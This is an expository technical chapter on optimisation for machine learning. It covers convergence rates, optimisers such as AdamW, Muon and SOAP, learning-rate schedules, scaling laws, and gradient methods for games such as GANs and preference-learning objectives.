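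Larger batches reduce the noise, which extends the period in which momentum helps. Suppose LR/s = 100, where s is now the noise of a single example, and the budget is a million examples. The noise term is then sR/1,000 however we divide the examples into batches. Ignoring constants, plain stochastic gradient descent needs 100,000 steps, in batches of 10, to bring its other term down to this level. The accelerated method needs 316 steps, in batches of about 3,160. Taking fewer steps in sequence can save time when many processors can share a batch. With batches of 10, momentum would not improve the order of the error.

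### Models that fit every example

Models with more parameters than examples can often fit every example exactly. Each example's gradient is zero at such a fit, so the gradient noise fades as the optimiser approaches it.

Suppose a linear model has loss ½(aᵢᵀx − bᵢ)² on example i, where aᵢ has length 1, and some x* satisfies aᵢᵀx* = bᵢ for all m examples. A gradient step of size 1 on a random example i removes the part of x − x* along aᵢ. If B is the matrix with rows aᵢ, the squared distance to x* falls on average by ‖B(x − x*)‖²/m. When x* is the solution nearest to the start, this is at least a fraction σ_min²/m of the squared distance, where σ_min is the smallest non-zero singular value of B. For the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), each step reduces the squared distance by at least 20% on average. Convergence is linear even though the examples are chosen at random, and the rate again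 depends on a lower bound on the non-zero singular values.

If the examples conflict, convergence is no longer linear. With the two equations x = 1 and x = −1, the average loss is smallest at 0, but neither example's gradient is zero there. With a constant step size of 0.1, the iterate keeps fluctuating at a typical distance of 0.23 from the minimum. A smaller step size reduces this distance but also slows progress.

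Language models are in the second situation during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so no model predicts every next word with certainty. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to the losses of such models and estimated that a loss of about 2 would remain however large the model and data set became. The sublinear bounds for noisy gradients are therefore the relevant ones for pretraining.

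### Nonconvex losses

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, and for general nonconvex functions even finding a point with a small gradient is slow. A gradient step of size 1/L lowers an L-smooth function by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), so if the function can fall by at most Δ, gradient descent finds a gradient of norm ε or less within 2LΔ/ε² steps. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, credits Carmon and colleagues with the matching lower bound of order 1/ε², so momentum cannot improve the order on this class. If the second derivatives also change at a limited rate, momentum can improve the order to 1/ε^{7/4}, or to 1/ε^{5/3} if the third derivatives do so as well. Zhou proved that these two exponents are optimal, using a construction discovered with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. For ε = 10⁻⁴, with the other constants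 equal to 1, the three orders give 100 million, 10 million and about 5 million steps, against 100 for smooth convex functions. The point found need not be a local minimum. Real training runs make useful progress in far fewer steps, so this worst case describes them poorly.

### Adam, Muon and the choice of geometry

Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square. It moves the parameter by −ηm/√v, with a small constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. AdamW, for years the standard optimiser for language models, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. Muon works on whole weight matrices. It averages the gradients into a matrix M, takes the singular value decomposition M = PΣQᵀ, and moves along −PQᵀ, so every non-zero singular value of the update is 1. In practice, a few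 Newton–Schulz iterations, which use only matrix multiplications, approximate PQᵀ without computing the decomposition.

Muon, like Adam, leaves the span of the gradients, but unlike Adam it can also move a weight whose gradient has always been zero. For example, if M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then PQᵀ has rows (2, 1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5, so the bottom-left weight moves although its gradient is 0. The zero-respecting version of the lower bound therefore covers Adam but not Muon.

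The lower bounds for general methods still apply to both methods, because both use only gradients of the loss at the points they visit. For either one, a resisting oracle can construct a smooth convex function that gives a lower bound of the same order, 1/k².

These optimisers can still do better on the functions that occur in practice, because they change which functions are easy. Weissmann writes such methods as

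x_{k+1} = x_k − α_k D_k ∇f(x_k),

where D_k is a positive definite matrix called the preconditioner. With a fixed D, this is gradient descent after a linear change of variables, and the condition number in the new variables determines the rate.

For example, ½(10,000x₁² + x₂²) has κ = 10,000. Dividing each component of the gradient by its own curvature reduces this to 1, and a single step reaches the minimum. If we rotate the function by 45 degrees, both coordinates have the same curvature, 5,000.5. Rescaling them separately now achieves nothing, while a full matrix D can still reduce κ to 1. This is one reason to expect more from methods that use matrices, such as Muon, Shampoo and SOAP. (SOAP runs Adam in coordinates that Shampoo has rotated.)

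Whether a preconditioner D helps depends on the function. One suited to the first valley would turn a round bowl into a valley with κ = 10,000. On Nesterov's chain every coordinate has the same curvature, so rescaling each coordinate by its curvature leaves κ unchanged. The lower bound concerns the worst function in a class, and each preconditioner does badly on a different function, so the bound cannot rank preconditioners and choosing between them takes experiments.

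### Learning-rate schedules

Although the training loss is not convex, some training behaviour closely follows a bound from convex theory. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss curves of language models with a bound for stochastic gradient descent on convex functions that need not be smooth or strongly convex.

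A schedule determines how the step size, or learning rate, changes during a run. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. Another common schedule keeps it constant and then lowers it linearly to zero in a final phase called the cooldown. In real runs the loss drops sharply at the start of the cooldown, and the convex bound drops in the same way.

The bound also gives a reason to cool down. If D is the distance to the solution and G limits the gradient norms, the guarantee with the best constant step size is

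(DG/√T) √(1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1)).

The sum grows like ln T, and a cooldown over a fixed fraction of the run removes this growth. For T = 50,000, the bound is about 3.5 DG/√T with a constant step size, 2.2 DG/√T with a cooldown over the last fifth of the run, and 2.0 DG/√T with a linear decrease from the start.

Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to set learning rates for models of 124 and 210 million parameters. The learning rate that minimises the bound falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, so a rate tuned for 50,000 steps is too high for a longer run. Under the bound, a run extended to 100,000 steps should continue at 0.525 times the original rate, and one extended to 200,000 steps at 0.375 times. These changes lowered the loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the original rate, at which the runs would have needed to be 6% and 7% longer to achieve the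 same improvement. The bound also predicted that switching from a 20% cooldown to a linear decrease would roughly double the best learning rate, and the result of a sweep on the 124-million-parameter model matched this prediction almost exactly.

The theorem is about stochastic gradient descent, while the language models used AdamW, and Schaipp and colleagues have no explanation for why a convex bound fits a nonconvex problem. Even so, the fit suggests that training resembles the convex class with the 1/√T bound more than Nesterov's smooth functions with exact gradients. The sharp drop in the bound appears only if the gradient norms do not go to zero, either because of noise or because the function has corners. Gradient norms do not go to zero in real training either. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that they rise as the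 learning rate falls, for every optimiser they logged.

### Power-law loss curves

The loss of a language model typically falls as a power of the amount of training rather than at a linear rate. A quadratic function with widely spread curvatures behaves the same way.

Volkova and colleagues, building on work by Bach, consider a quadratic whose i-th curvature is L/iᵃ and whose starting error along that direction is proportional to 1/i^{b/2}. After k steps, gradient descent has nearly eliminated the error along directions with curvature well above L/k and hardly changed the rest. The directions that remain are those with i above about k^{1/a}. Adding up their contributions gives a gap of order 1/k^ω, where

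ω = 1 + (b − 1)/a.

Accelerated gradient descent improves the exponent from ω to ω + 1. For a = b = 2, gradient descent's rate is 1/k^1.5 and the accelerated rate is 1/k^2.5. The solution is at a finite distance only if b is above 1, and the exponents are then above 1 and 2. As b approaches 1, they fall towards 1 and 2, the worst-case exponents of gradient descent and of Nesterov's bound.

A model of finite size has a smallest curvature. Volkova and colleagues represent a model of size d by keeping only the first d directions, so the smallest curvature is L/dᵃ. Gradient descent follows the power law for about dᵃ steps, then begins to converge linearly. With d = 1,000 and a = 2, linear convergence begins after about a million steps. The quadratic is strongly convex throughout, but its smallest curvature is too small to matter in a shorter run, as on Nesterov's long chains.

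The directions left out add an error that depends only on d. In total, the loss is a constant plus a power of the model size plus a power of the number of steps. This is the form of the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers fit to real language models:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), and α and β are exponents found by fitting.

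To test this form, Volkova and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers, in more than 250 runs. Fitting all five constants separately for each optimiser gave unstable results. For AdamW, the estimate of A was 4,966 with an error of 4,612, because a change in the exponent can compensate for a change in A. They therefore used AdamW's exponents for every optimiser and fitted only two factors for each of the others, one multiplying N and one multiplying D. When they fitted both versions to models below a billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, sharing the exponents more than halved the prediction error.

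In these fits, the choice of optimiser hardly affects the factor for model size. The factor for data is 1.41 for Muon and 1.75 for SOAP on Llama-type models, and 2.08 for Muon and 2.57 for SOAP on OLMo-type models. On the Llama-type models, AdamW would therefore need 1.41 times as many tokens as Muon to bring the data term to the same level.

### Tuned comparisons of optimisers

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, so comparisons of optimisers depend heavily on tuning. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can amount to a 40% change in compute.

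Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed, as large a gain as had been claimed for many new optimisers. They tuned eleven optimisers one setting at a time on models of 130 to 520 million parameters and extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. No method was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest methods all multiplied gradients by matrices, but at 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW and no longer improved results on downstream tests.

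Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage over AdamW declines as models grow. They scaled the learning rate with model size using a theory of wide networks and made the weight decay inversely proportional to the width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo remained about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its advantage at the largest size fell below 1.1 times. Poor tuning is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the decline.

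| Comparison | Largest model | Speed-up over AdamW | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 1.2 billion | up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 | tokens |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | about 1.4 at every size | compute, without the optimiser's own |
| Volkova and colleagues, Muon | 1.5 billion | 1.4 or 2.1, depending on the model family | tokens |

Batch size also changes the ranking of optimisers. In the runs of Semenov and colleagues, AdEMAMix and MARS, two variants of AdamW with extra averaging or noise reduction, beat Muon at 720 million parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the two studies to Semenov's smaller batches, where averaging out noise should matter more. This explanation fits AdEMAMix but not MARS, which did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as they grew. Differences in tuning may explain the rest. Methods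 that use only the sign of each gradient component, such as Lion, also needed large batches, since noise easily flips a sign.

Muon seems to benefit from large batches too. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active per token, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss and better downstream results than AdamW while using twice the batch size for most of the run.

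An optimiser that needs fewer tokens does not necessarily train faster. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW from identical starting points on two language models and two image models. Muon won every comparison with equal data. When compared on measured training time, Muon won on images but AdamW won on language, because computing the updates in the reference version of Muon took more than half of the training time. Muon's results also worsened more than AdamW's when the experimenters picked settings at random from a fixed list. In the timings of Volkova and colleagues, Muon's running-time factor was only 1.01, while SOAP's was 1.44.

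For models of about a billion parameters, a well-tuned matrix method saves roughly 10% to 30% of the tokens in most of these comparisons. Whether it also saves time depends on the implementation and the hardware, so it is worth timing it against AdamW before a long run. A small tuning budget is a reason to choose AdamW.

### A better rate or a better constant

The speed-up from a better convergence rate would keep growing as the run gets longer, whereas the speed-up from a better constant would stay the same.

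The measured gains mostly look like better constants. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fits a power law to loss against compute for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, and all three exponents are about 0.05. To reach the target loss, AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. The steady factor of 1.4 found by Qiu and colleagues also suggests a better constant.

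The fits by Volkova and colleagues are weaker evidence on this question because they assume equal exponents. On the OLMo models, the shared law also fits Muon's losses much less closely than a separate law does. In their quadratic model, acceleration changes the exponent. They reconcile this with the shared law by assuming that theoretical losses convert to measured losses differently for each optimiser.

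*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) gives some evidence for a better rate in a simpler setting. Ramani and Jain trained only the last layer of small networks whose other weights were random, which makes the loss quadratic, and measured how the loss fell with the number of trainable weights. For data with a spread of curvatures like that of language, the exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. Gradient descent had only 2,000 steps and left the directions of low curvature mostly unlearned, while the Muon stand-in, a matrix preconditioner, learned them at a more even rate. The exponents differed little when the curvatures were similar. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models, and the shrinking speed-ups at 1.2 billion parameters are evidence against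 this.

Wen, Hall and colleagues found that, within one model size, the advantage of matrix methods grew with the amount of data, up to eight times the usual ratio of data to parameters. A better convergence rate would produce this pattern, but the range is too short to distinguish it from a slowly changing constant factor.

### Weight decay

A weight decay penalty of (λ/2)‖x‖² makes any convex loss λ-strongly convex, so gradient descent and momentum methods converge linearly.

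But they converge to the minimum of the penalised loss, which differs from the original. If the original solution is at distance R from zero, keeping the original loss within ε of its minimum requires a λ of about ε/R². As with the penalty used earlier to compare games and minimisation, the condition number then grows as ε shrinks, and a momentum method again converges at the 1/k² rate, up to a logarithmic factor. A penalty therefore cannot beat Nesterov's bound on the original problem. It speeds up training only if the penalised solution is acceptable, for instance because it does better on new data.

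Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that, in many layers of a language model, weight decay controls how fast the weights change direction. The network rescales the signals passing through these layers, so multiplying a whole weight matrix by a positive number hardly changes the output. Making the weights smaller therefore hardly improves the loss by itself.

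Suppose each update has length ηU and is roughly perpendicular to the weights, which have norm R. The update raises R² by η²U², and weight decay lowers it by about 2ηλR². When these balance, each step turns the weights by an angle of about

ηU/R = √(2ηλ).

For η = 0.002 and λ = 0.1, the angle is 0.02 radians. Momentum makes successive updates similar and changes the constant, but the angle still depends mainly on the product ηλ. Changing the weight decay therefore also changes the effective learning rate, so weight decay and learning rate need tuning together.

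Wen, Dang and colleagues tested this idea by fixing the norms of the weights and of the updates, which sets the angle directly. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with fixed norms was 20% to 30% more token-efficient than AdamW, compared with about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay. The advantage grew with longer runs. When they varied the network's depth or width, the best learning rate changed by a factor of only about 1.4 with fixed norms, compared with 2 to 4 with ordinary weight decay.

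### When to stop

Stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. On a quadratic, k steps of gradient descent from zero with step size η remove a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵏ of the error along a direction of curvature h. Minimising with the penalty (λ/2)‖x‖² added removes a fraction h/(h + λ). When λ = 1/(ηk), the two fractions are close, and both methods remove most of the error along steep directions and little along flat ones. At curvature λ/10, both remove about 9%; at curvature λ, early stopping removes 63% and the penalty 50%; and at 10λ, they remove nearly 100% and 91%.

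This makes the eventual linear rate less important. If the flat directions mostly reflect noise in a limited data set, finishing the optimisation can make predictions on new data worse. The useful way to compare optimisers is then by their loss at the planned end of the run. Wen, Hall and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times while the learning rate was falling, so a ranking taken halfway through can be wrong.

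The best learning rate for a run of T steps falls like 1/√T, so a run stopped partway through a cosine schedule has used the wrong rate for its length and has not completed its cooldown. With a constant rate followed by a cooldown, practitioners can choose the stopping time later, because the cooldown can start from any saved checkpoint. A faster optimiser changes the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon, so with Muon it is better to train a somewhat larger model on less text.

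## Choosing an optimiser when training has several players

With one objective, a poor choice of optimiser mostly wastes compute. On a smooth convex function, gradient descent with step size 1/L always approaches the minimum value, and better methods only do so faster. With several players, whether training converges can depend on the optimiser. On a bilinear game, simultaneous gradient steps diverge at every step size, so tuning the learning rate cannot make them converge.

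### Which training set-ups are games

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into images or other data, and the discriminator scores how real an example looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real examples from generated ones, and the generator to raise the discriminator's scores for its output.

*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes a very simple GAN. The real data follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean m, the generator adds θ to its noise, and the discriminator gives an example x the score wᵀx. The discriminator maximises the average score of real data minus that of generated data, wᵀ(m − θ), and the generator minimises it. This is the game xy with its solution moved to θ = m and w = 0. In simulations that capped the discriminator's weights, gradient descent by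 both players settled into a cycle around the solution. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator steps did no more than narrow the cycle.

In adversarial training, one player sets a model's weights and the other makes small changes to the inputs to raise the model's loss. Practitioners usually recompute the attack for each batch with several gradient steps. If the attacker found its best response every time, the model would face ordinary minimisation of the worst-case loss

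Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

This removes the rotation, but Φ can have corners. For the game xy with y between −1 and 1, Φ(x) = |x|, and gradient descent with a constant step eventually jumps back and forth across 0.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself, so each improvement also strengthens its opponent. A language model can learn from human preferences in the same way, with two copies competing to give the response that people prefer.

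### Early experiments on adversarial networks

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested methods designed for games by training GANs with them. Most measured the inception score, which is higher when a classifier assigns each generated image to one class with high probability and the images together cover many classes.

Daskalakis and colleagues combined Adam with the optimistic gradient method, which uses the previous gradient to predict the next one. Their first test used 40,000 short DNA sequences from a known distribution, so they could measure exactly how far each generator was from that distribution. They trained 50 models for each optimiser and learning rate. When they selected models by the discriminator's loss on held-out data, optimistic gradient descent came closer to the true distribution than variants of ordinary gradient descent. At the end of training, optimistic Adam came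 closest.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, optimistic Adam also reached higher inception scores than Adam, over 35 runs. Both optimisers used the same learning rate, taken from earlier work with Adam, so the comparison does not show how each would perform at its own best learning rate. The same paper's theorem for bilinear games guarantees only that the last iterate ends up within a distance of the solution that depends on the step size. *Interaction Matters* (2018) then proved that the last iterate converges to the solution itself at a linear rate.

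In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), Gidel, Berard and colleagues tuned each optimiser's settings and trained for 500,000 generator updates with five random seeds. They used a small network with capped discriminator weights (WGAN) and a larger one with a gradient penalty (WGAN-GP). The table gives their best inception scores on CIFAR-10.

| Optimiser | WGAN, last iterate | WGAN-GP, last iterate | WGAN-GP, average of iterates |
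|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous | 6.05 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Adam, alternating, five discriminator steps | 5.45 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Adam with extragradient | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 7.98 | 8.18 |

The best score, 8.47, beat the previous published record of 8.2. On the larger network, extragradient beat alternating Adam by 0.33 without averaging, but averaging raised alternating Adam's score by 0.44. On the smaller network, optimistic Adam did worse than simultaneous Adam, and averaging brought no consistent gain. Extragradient computes two gradients per update, so it uses more compute than simultaneous Adam for the same number of updates.

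*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) reports that an extragradient step stabilised Adam on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Without that step, performance tended to drop later in training.

The evidence for negative momentum is weaker. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with alternating updates and the original zero-sum GAN loss, which is known to be hard to train. They varied the discriminator's momentum and step size and kept the generator's momentum at +0.5. Negative discriminator momentum generally gave better samples, but they present the results as grids of colours and images, without numerical scores. Most GANs also use a different generator loss, so the gain may not carry over.

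### What practitioners adopted

Practitioners already used some of these ideas. According to Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, they widely preferred alternating updates, and the momentum values in published GANs had fallen over the years, to zero in some of the most successful ones. Gidel, Berard and colleagues note that some GANs already output a moving average of their weights. The later StyleGAN image generators were also trained with alternating updates, Adam with zero momentum and a moving average of the generator's weights, but without an extragradient step or negative momentum.

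StyleGAN also penalises the size of the discriminator's gradient with respect to real images. The game of learning a mean shows how such a penalty helps. The gradient of the score wᵀx with respect to x is w, so the objective becomes

wᵀ(m − θ) − (γ/2)‖w‖².

For γ below 2, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are now γ/2 ± i√(1 − γ²/4). A simultaneous step of size η then multiplies the squared distance in the long run by 1 − ηγ + η², which is below 1 whenever η is smaller than γ. Curvature for one player is therefore enough to make the simplest method converge. The penalty in the simulations of Daskalakis and colleagues pulled the length of w towards 1 instead of 0, which helps explain why the cycle remained.

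### How noise breaks extragradient

GAN training uses random batches, and the resulting noise interacts badly with rotation. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a game made of many copies of xy, one for each training example. A batch supplies gradients only for the copies it contains. Every example's gradient is zero at the solution. In minimisation, this is the favourable case where stochastic gradient descent still converges linearly.

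Here, stochastic extragradient draws one batch for the trial step and an independent batch for the update. The effect on each copy depends on which batches contain it:

- A copy in both batches takes a true extragradient step, which multiplies its squared distance from the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴.
- A copy in the update batch alone takes no trial step. Its update is a plain simultaneous step, which multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η².
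- A copy outside the update batch does not move.

If each batch contains a fraction p of the examples, the average factor is

1 + p(1 − 2p)η² + p²η⁴.

When p is ½ or less, this factor exceeds 1 for every step size, so the expected squared distance grows geometrically. With η = ½ and batches of a tenth of the data, it grows by about 2% per step; with full batches, it would shrink by 19%.

### Remedies for noise

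Using the same batch for both steps fixes the problem in this example, because every copy that moves then takes a true extragradient step. But when the examples conflict, a constant step size still leaves the players fluctuating around the solution, as it does with one objective.

Separate step sizes also work here. If the trial step has size γ and the update has size η, the average factor becomes

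1 + pη² − p²ηγ(2 − ηγ).

The expansion depends only on η, while the pull towards the solution grows with ηγ as long as ηγ is below 1. When each batch holds a tenth of the data and both step sizes are 0.1, the squared distance to the solution grows by 0.08% per step. Raising only the trial step size, γ, to 1 makes the squared distance shrink by 0.09% per step.

Larger batches reduce the noise directly. Chavdarova and colleagues cite an ImageNet result where an eightfold increase in batch size improved a GAN's inception score by 46%. They contrast this with a large study that found batch size had only a marginal effect on training with one objective.

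Averaging has a guarantee under noise if the players' choices stay within a bounded set. But *Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* (Loizou, Berard and colleagues, 2020) describes runs in which the players drift outwards and circle near the boundary while their average approaches the solution. When the losses are not convex, the average of such a cycle may not be a solution.

To remove noise from batch gradients, variance reduction occasionally saves a snapshot of the parameters and computes the full gradient there. It estimates the gradient at the current point as the batch gradient there, minus the same batch's gradient at the snapshot, plus the full gradient at the snapshot. As the current point and the snapshot both approach the solution, the noise in the two batch gradients cancels. Chavdarova and colleagues combined this estimate with extragradient and proved a linear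 rate for strongly monotone games. On a bilinear test problem with 100 examples, only the variants of their method converged, although they had no proof for this case.

They also trained deep GANs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the best Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated images. A lower distance is better.

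| Optimiser | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, alternating | 21.70 | 5.66 |
| Adam with extragradient | 18.65 | 5.14 |
| Variance-reduced extragradient | 23.56 | 4.81 |
| Variance-reduced, started from the best extragradient model | 16.77 | 4.88 |

With these deep networks, every run of Adam with extragradient eventually collapsed, while no variance-reduced run did. But the variance-reduced method took longer to converge, and one pass over the data takes about five times as much computation as with stochastic gradient descent. It may be most practical when used as in the last row, where training starts with a method that needs less computation and switches to the variance-reduced one before the first method collapses.

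Hamiltonian methods instead run gradient descent on H, half the squared norm of the players' combined gradient. Computing this from a single batch overestimates H by half the variance of the gradient noise on average, so descending the estimate would partly minimise the noise instead of solving the game. Loizou and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying gradients from two independent samples.

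On bilinear games with noisy gradients, their method converges linearly to a neighbourhood of the solution with a constant step size, and sublinearly to the solution itself with decreasing steps. With variance reduction, it converges linearly to the solution itself. These guarantees apply to the last iterate and extend to games that are sufficiently bilinear. In their tests on both kinds of game, the variance-reduced version was faster than Chavdarova and colleagues' method. As in the noiseless case, the drawback is that H is also zero at points that are not equilibria.

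If the game has enough curvature, none of these remedies is essential. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent and Consensus Optimization for Smooth Games* (Loizou, Berard and colleagues, 2021) studies games where v(w)ᵀ(w − w*) ≥ μ‖w − w*‖² for some positive μ, so −v(w) always has a component towards the solution w*. In these games, plain stochastic gradient descent-ascent converges linearly to a neighbourhood of the solution with a constant step size, and at the rate 1/k to the solution itself if the step size decreases. Stochastic gradient descent behaves in much the same way on a strongly convex function.

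### Preference learning as a game

Developers often train language models on human comparisons between pairs of responses. The usual method fits a reward to each response and assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. This assumption makes preferences transitive, so if most people prefer A to B and B to C, most must prefer A to C.

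A population's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every person in it is consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a cycle that no reward can describe.

The alternative is a game in which each of two players chooses a policy, a list π of probabilities for giving each response. Let P be the matrix whose entries give the probability that people prefer one response to another. The first player wins against the policy π′ with probability πᵀPπ′, so the game is bilinear. Its Nash equilibrium is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the cycle above, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time.

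Developers usually also penalise a model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, the model before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_y ln(π_y/π_ref,y).

This makes the game strongly monotone in a geometry suited to probabilities. To check this, take two policies π and ρ for the same player and compute the quantity (v(w) − v(w′))ᵀ(w − w′) from the definition of a monotone game. Over both players, the bilinear terms cancel. For each player, the penalty leaves

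β Σ (π_y − ρ_y)(ln π_y − ln ρ_y) = β (KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)).

The divergence replaces the squared distance, and β replaces μ. The penalty guarantees a minimum level of conditioning, however poorly conditioned P is.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use this floor to get a linear rate. Let θ be the list of logits, the numbers that a softmax function turns into probabilities. Because the players are symmetric, one policy can play both sides. Each step of EGPO computes

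θ_trial = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπ,

and then repeats the calculation from the original θ with the trial policy in place of π.

The cycle of three responses shows what the penalty and the trial step each contribute. With a uniform reference model and η = 1, we can calculate how a small deviation from the equilibrium changes in one step:

| Penalty β | Plain step | EGPO step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | shrinks by 0.5% | shrinks by 1.5% |
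| 0.001 | grows by 0.4% | shrinks by 0.6% |

With the larger penalty even the plain method converges, while with the smaller one the trial step is necessary.

According to Zhou and colleagues, after T updates EGPO's last policy is within order (1 − ηβ)ᵀ of the solution of the penalised game, up to logarithmic factors. Noise of variance σ² adds an error of order σ²/(ηβ²) but leaves the rate unchanged. A guarantee for the last policy matters because averaging policies would mean storing and running every past version of the language model.

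The linear rate is not unique to EGPO. Zhou and colleagues compare it with earlier methods as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Method | Error in the penalised game after T updates | Holds for the last iterate? | Updates for a duality gap of ε without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | 1/T | no | 1/ε² |
| Nash-MD | (1 − ηβ)^T + η/β | yes | – |
| MPO | 1/(1 + ηβ)^T | yes | converges, no rate given |
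| EGPO | (1 − ηβ)^T | yes | 1/ε |

As with weight decay, the linear rate is for convergence to the solution of the penalised problem. To approach the original solution, β must shrink roughly in proportion to ε, which is why the last column lists 1/ε updates for EGPO. At a fixed step size, reducing β tenfold also raises the bound on the noise error a hundredfold.

The linear rate is proved only for policies with a separate parameter for every response, which no language model has. Many earlier methods solve an inner optimisation problem at each update, and with neural networks they can solve it only approximately, so errors build up. Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner problem by rewriting each EGPO update as a gradient step on a known preference loss. Their language-model experiments support the method in practice. After the same number of epochs, EGPO won more pairwise comparisons than the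 baselines, as judged by the preference model that defined the game.

### Nonconvex losses

With neural networks, each player's loss is nonconvex in its own parameters. Gidel, Berard and colleagues point out that a Nash equilibrium may then not exist. Gradient methods can also converge to points that are not equilibria. For example, let x minimise and y maximise

f(x, y) = −½x² + 2xy − y².

The Jacobian's eigenvalues are ½ ± 1.32i, so simultaneous steps with η below ½ converge to (0, 0). But when y = 0, the minimising player's loss is −½x², so that player can lower it by moving x away from 0. This means (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, and the game has none elsewhere.

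The point (0, 0) is still a solution in the sense that x = 0 minimises the worst-case loss. The best response to x is y = x, so the worst-case loss is Φ(x) = ½x². This is the sense that matters in adversarial training, where the model has to withstand the strongest attack.

Even if only the minimising player's loss is nonconvex, finding a nearly stationary point of Φ takes many gradient queries. Suppose f is smooth and concave in y, and y stays within a bounded set. Because Φ can have corners, theorists count the queries needed to bring the gradient norm of a smoothed version of Φ down to ε. For zero-respecting methods, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) proved lower bounds of order 1/ε³ with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with noisy ones in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*. Known methods match both bounds, up to a logarithmic factor in the first case.

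The hard function for exact gradients is again a chain. A block of coordinates of y separates each coordinate of x from the next, and information must pass through the whole block before the next coordinate of x can change.

Variance reduction does not lower the exponent 6, as Song and Xu (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction*, proved for methods with the same restriction. In minimisation it does help, as the comparison shows:

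| Problem | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients | Noisy, with variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex minimisation | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε³ |
| Nonconvex in x, strongly concave in y | √κ/ε² | κ/ε⁴ | κ^1.5/ε³ |
| Nonconvex in x, concave in y | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁶ |

κ is L divided by the minimum curvature in y. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, adding a second player raises the number of queries from ten thousand to a million with exact gradients, and from a hundred million to a trillion with noisy gradients.

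The third row follows from the second if we add a small penalty on y to supply the missing curvature. The penalty can be at most of order ε² if the smoothed gradient is to stay accurate to within ε, so κ is of order 1/ε². Substituting this into the second row gives 1/ε³, 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁶. The last two are equal because variance reduction lowers the power of 1/ε but raises the power of κ, and the two effects cancel. This argument explains the upper bounds, but Wu and colleagues note that the lower bounds need their own construction, because the best y in the older hard examples can leave the bounded set as the curvature shrinks.

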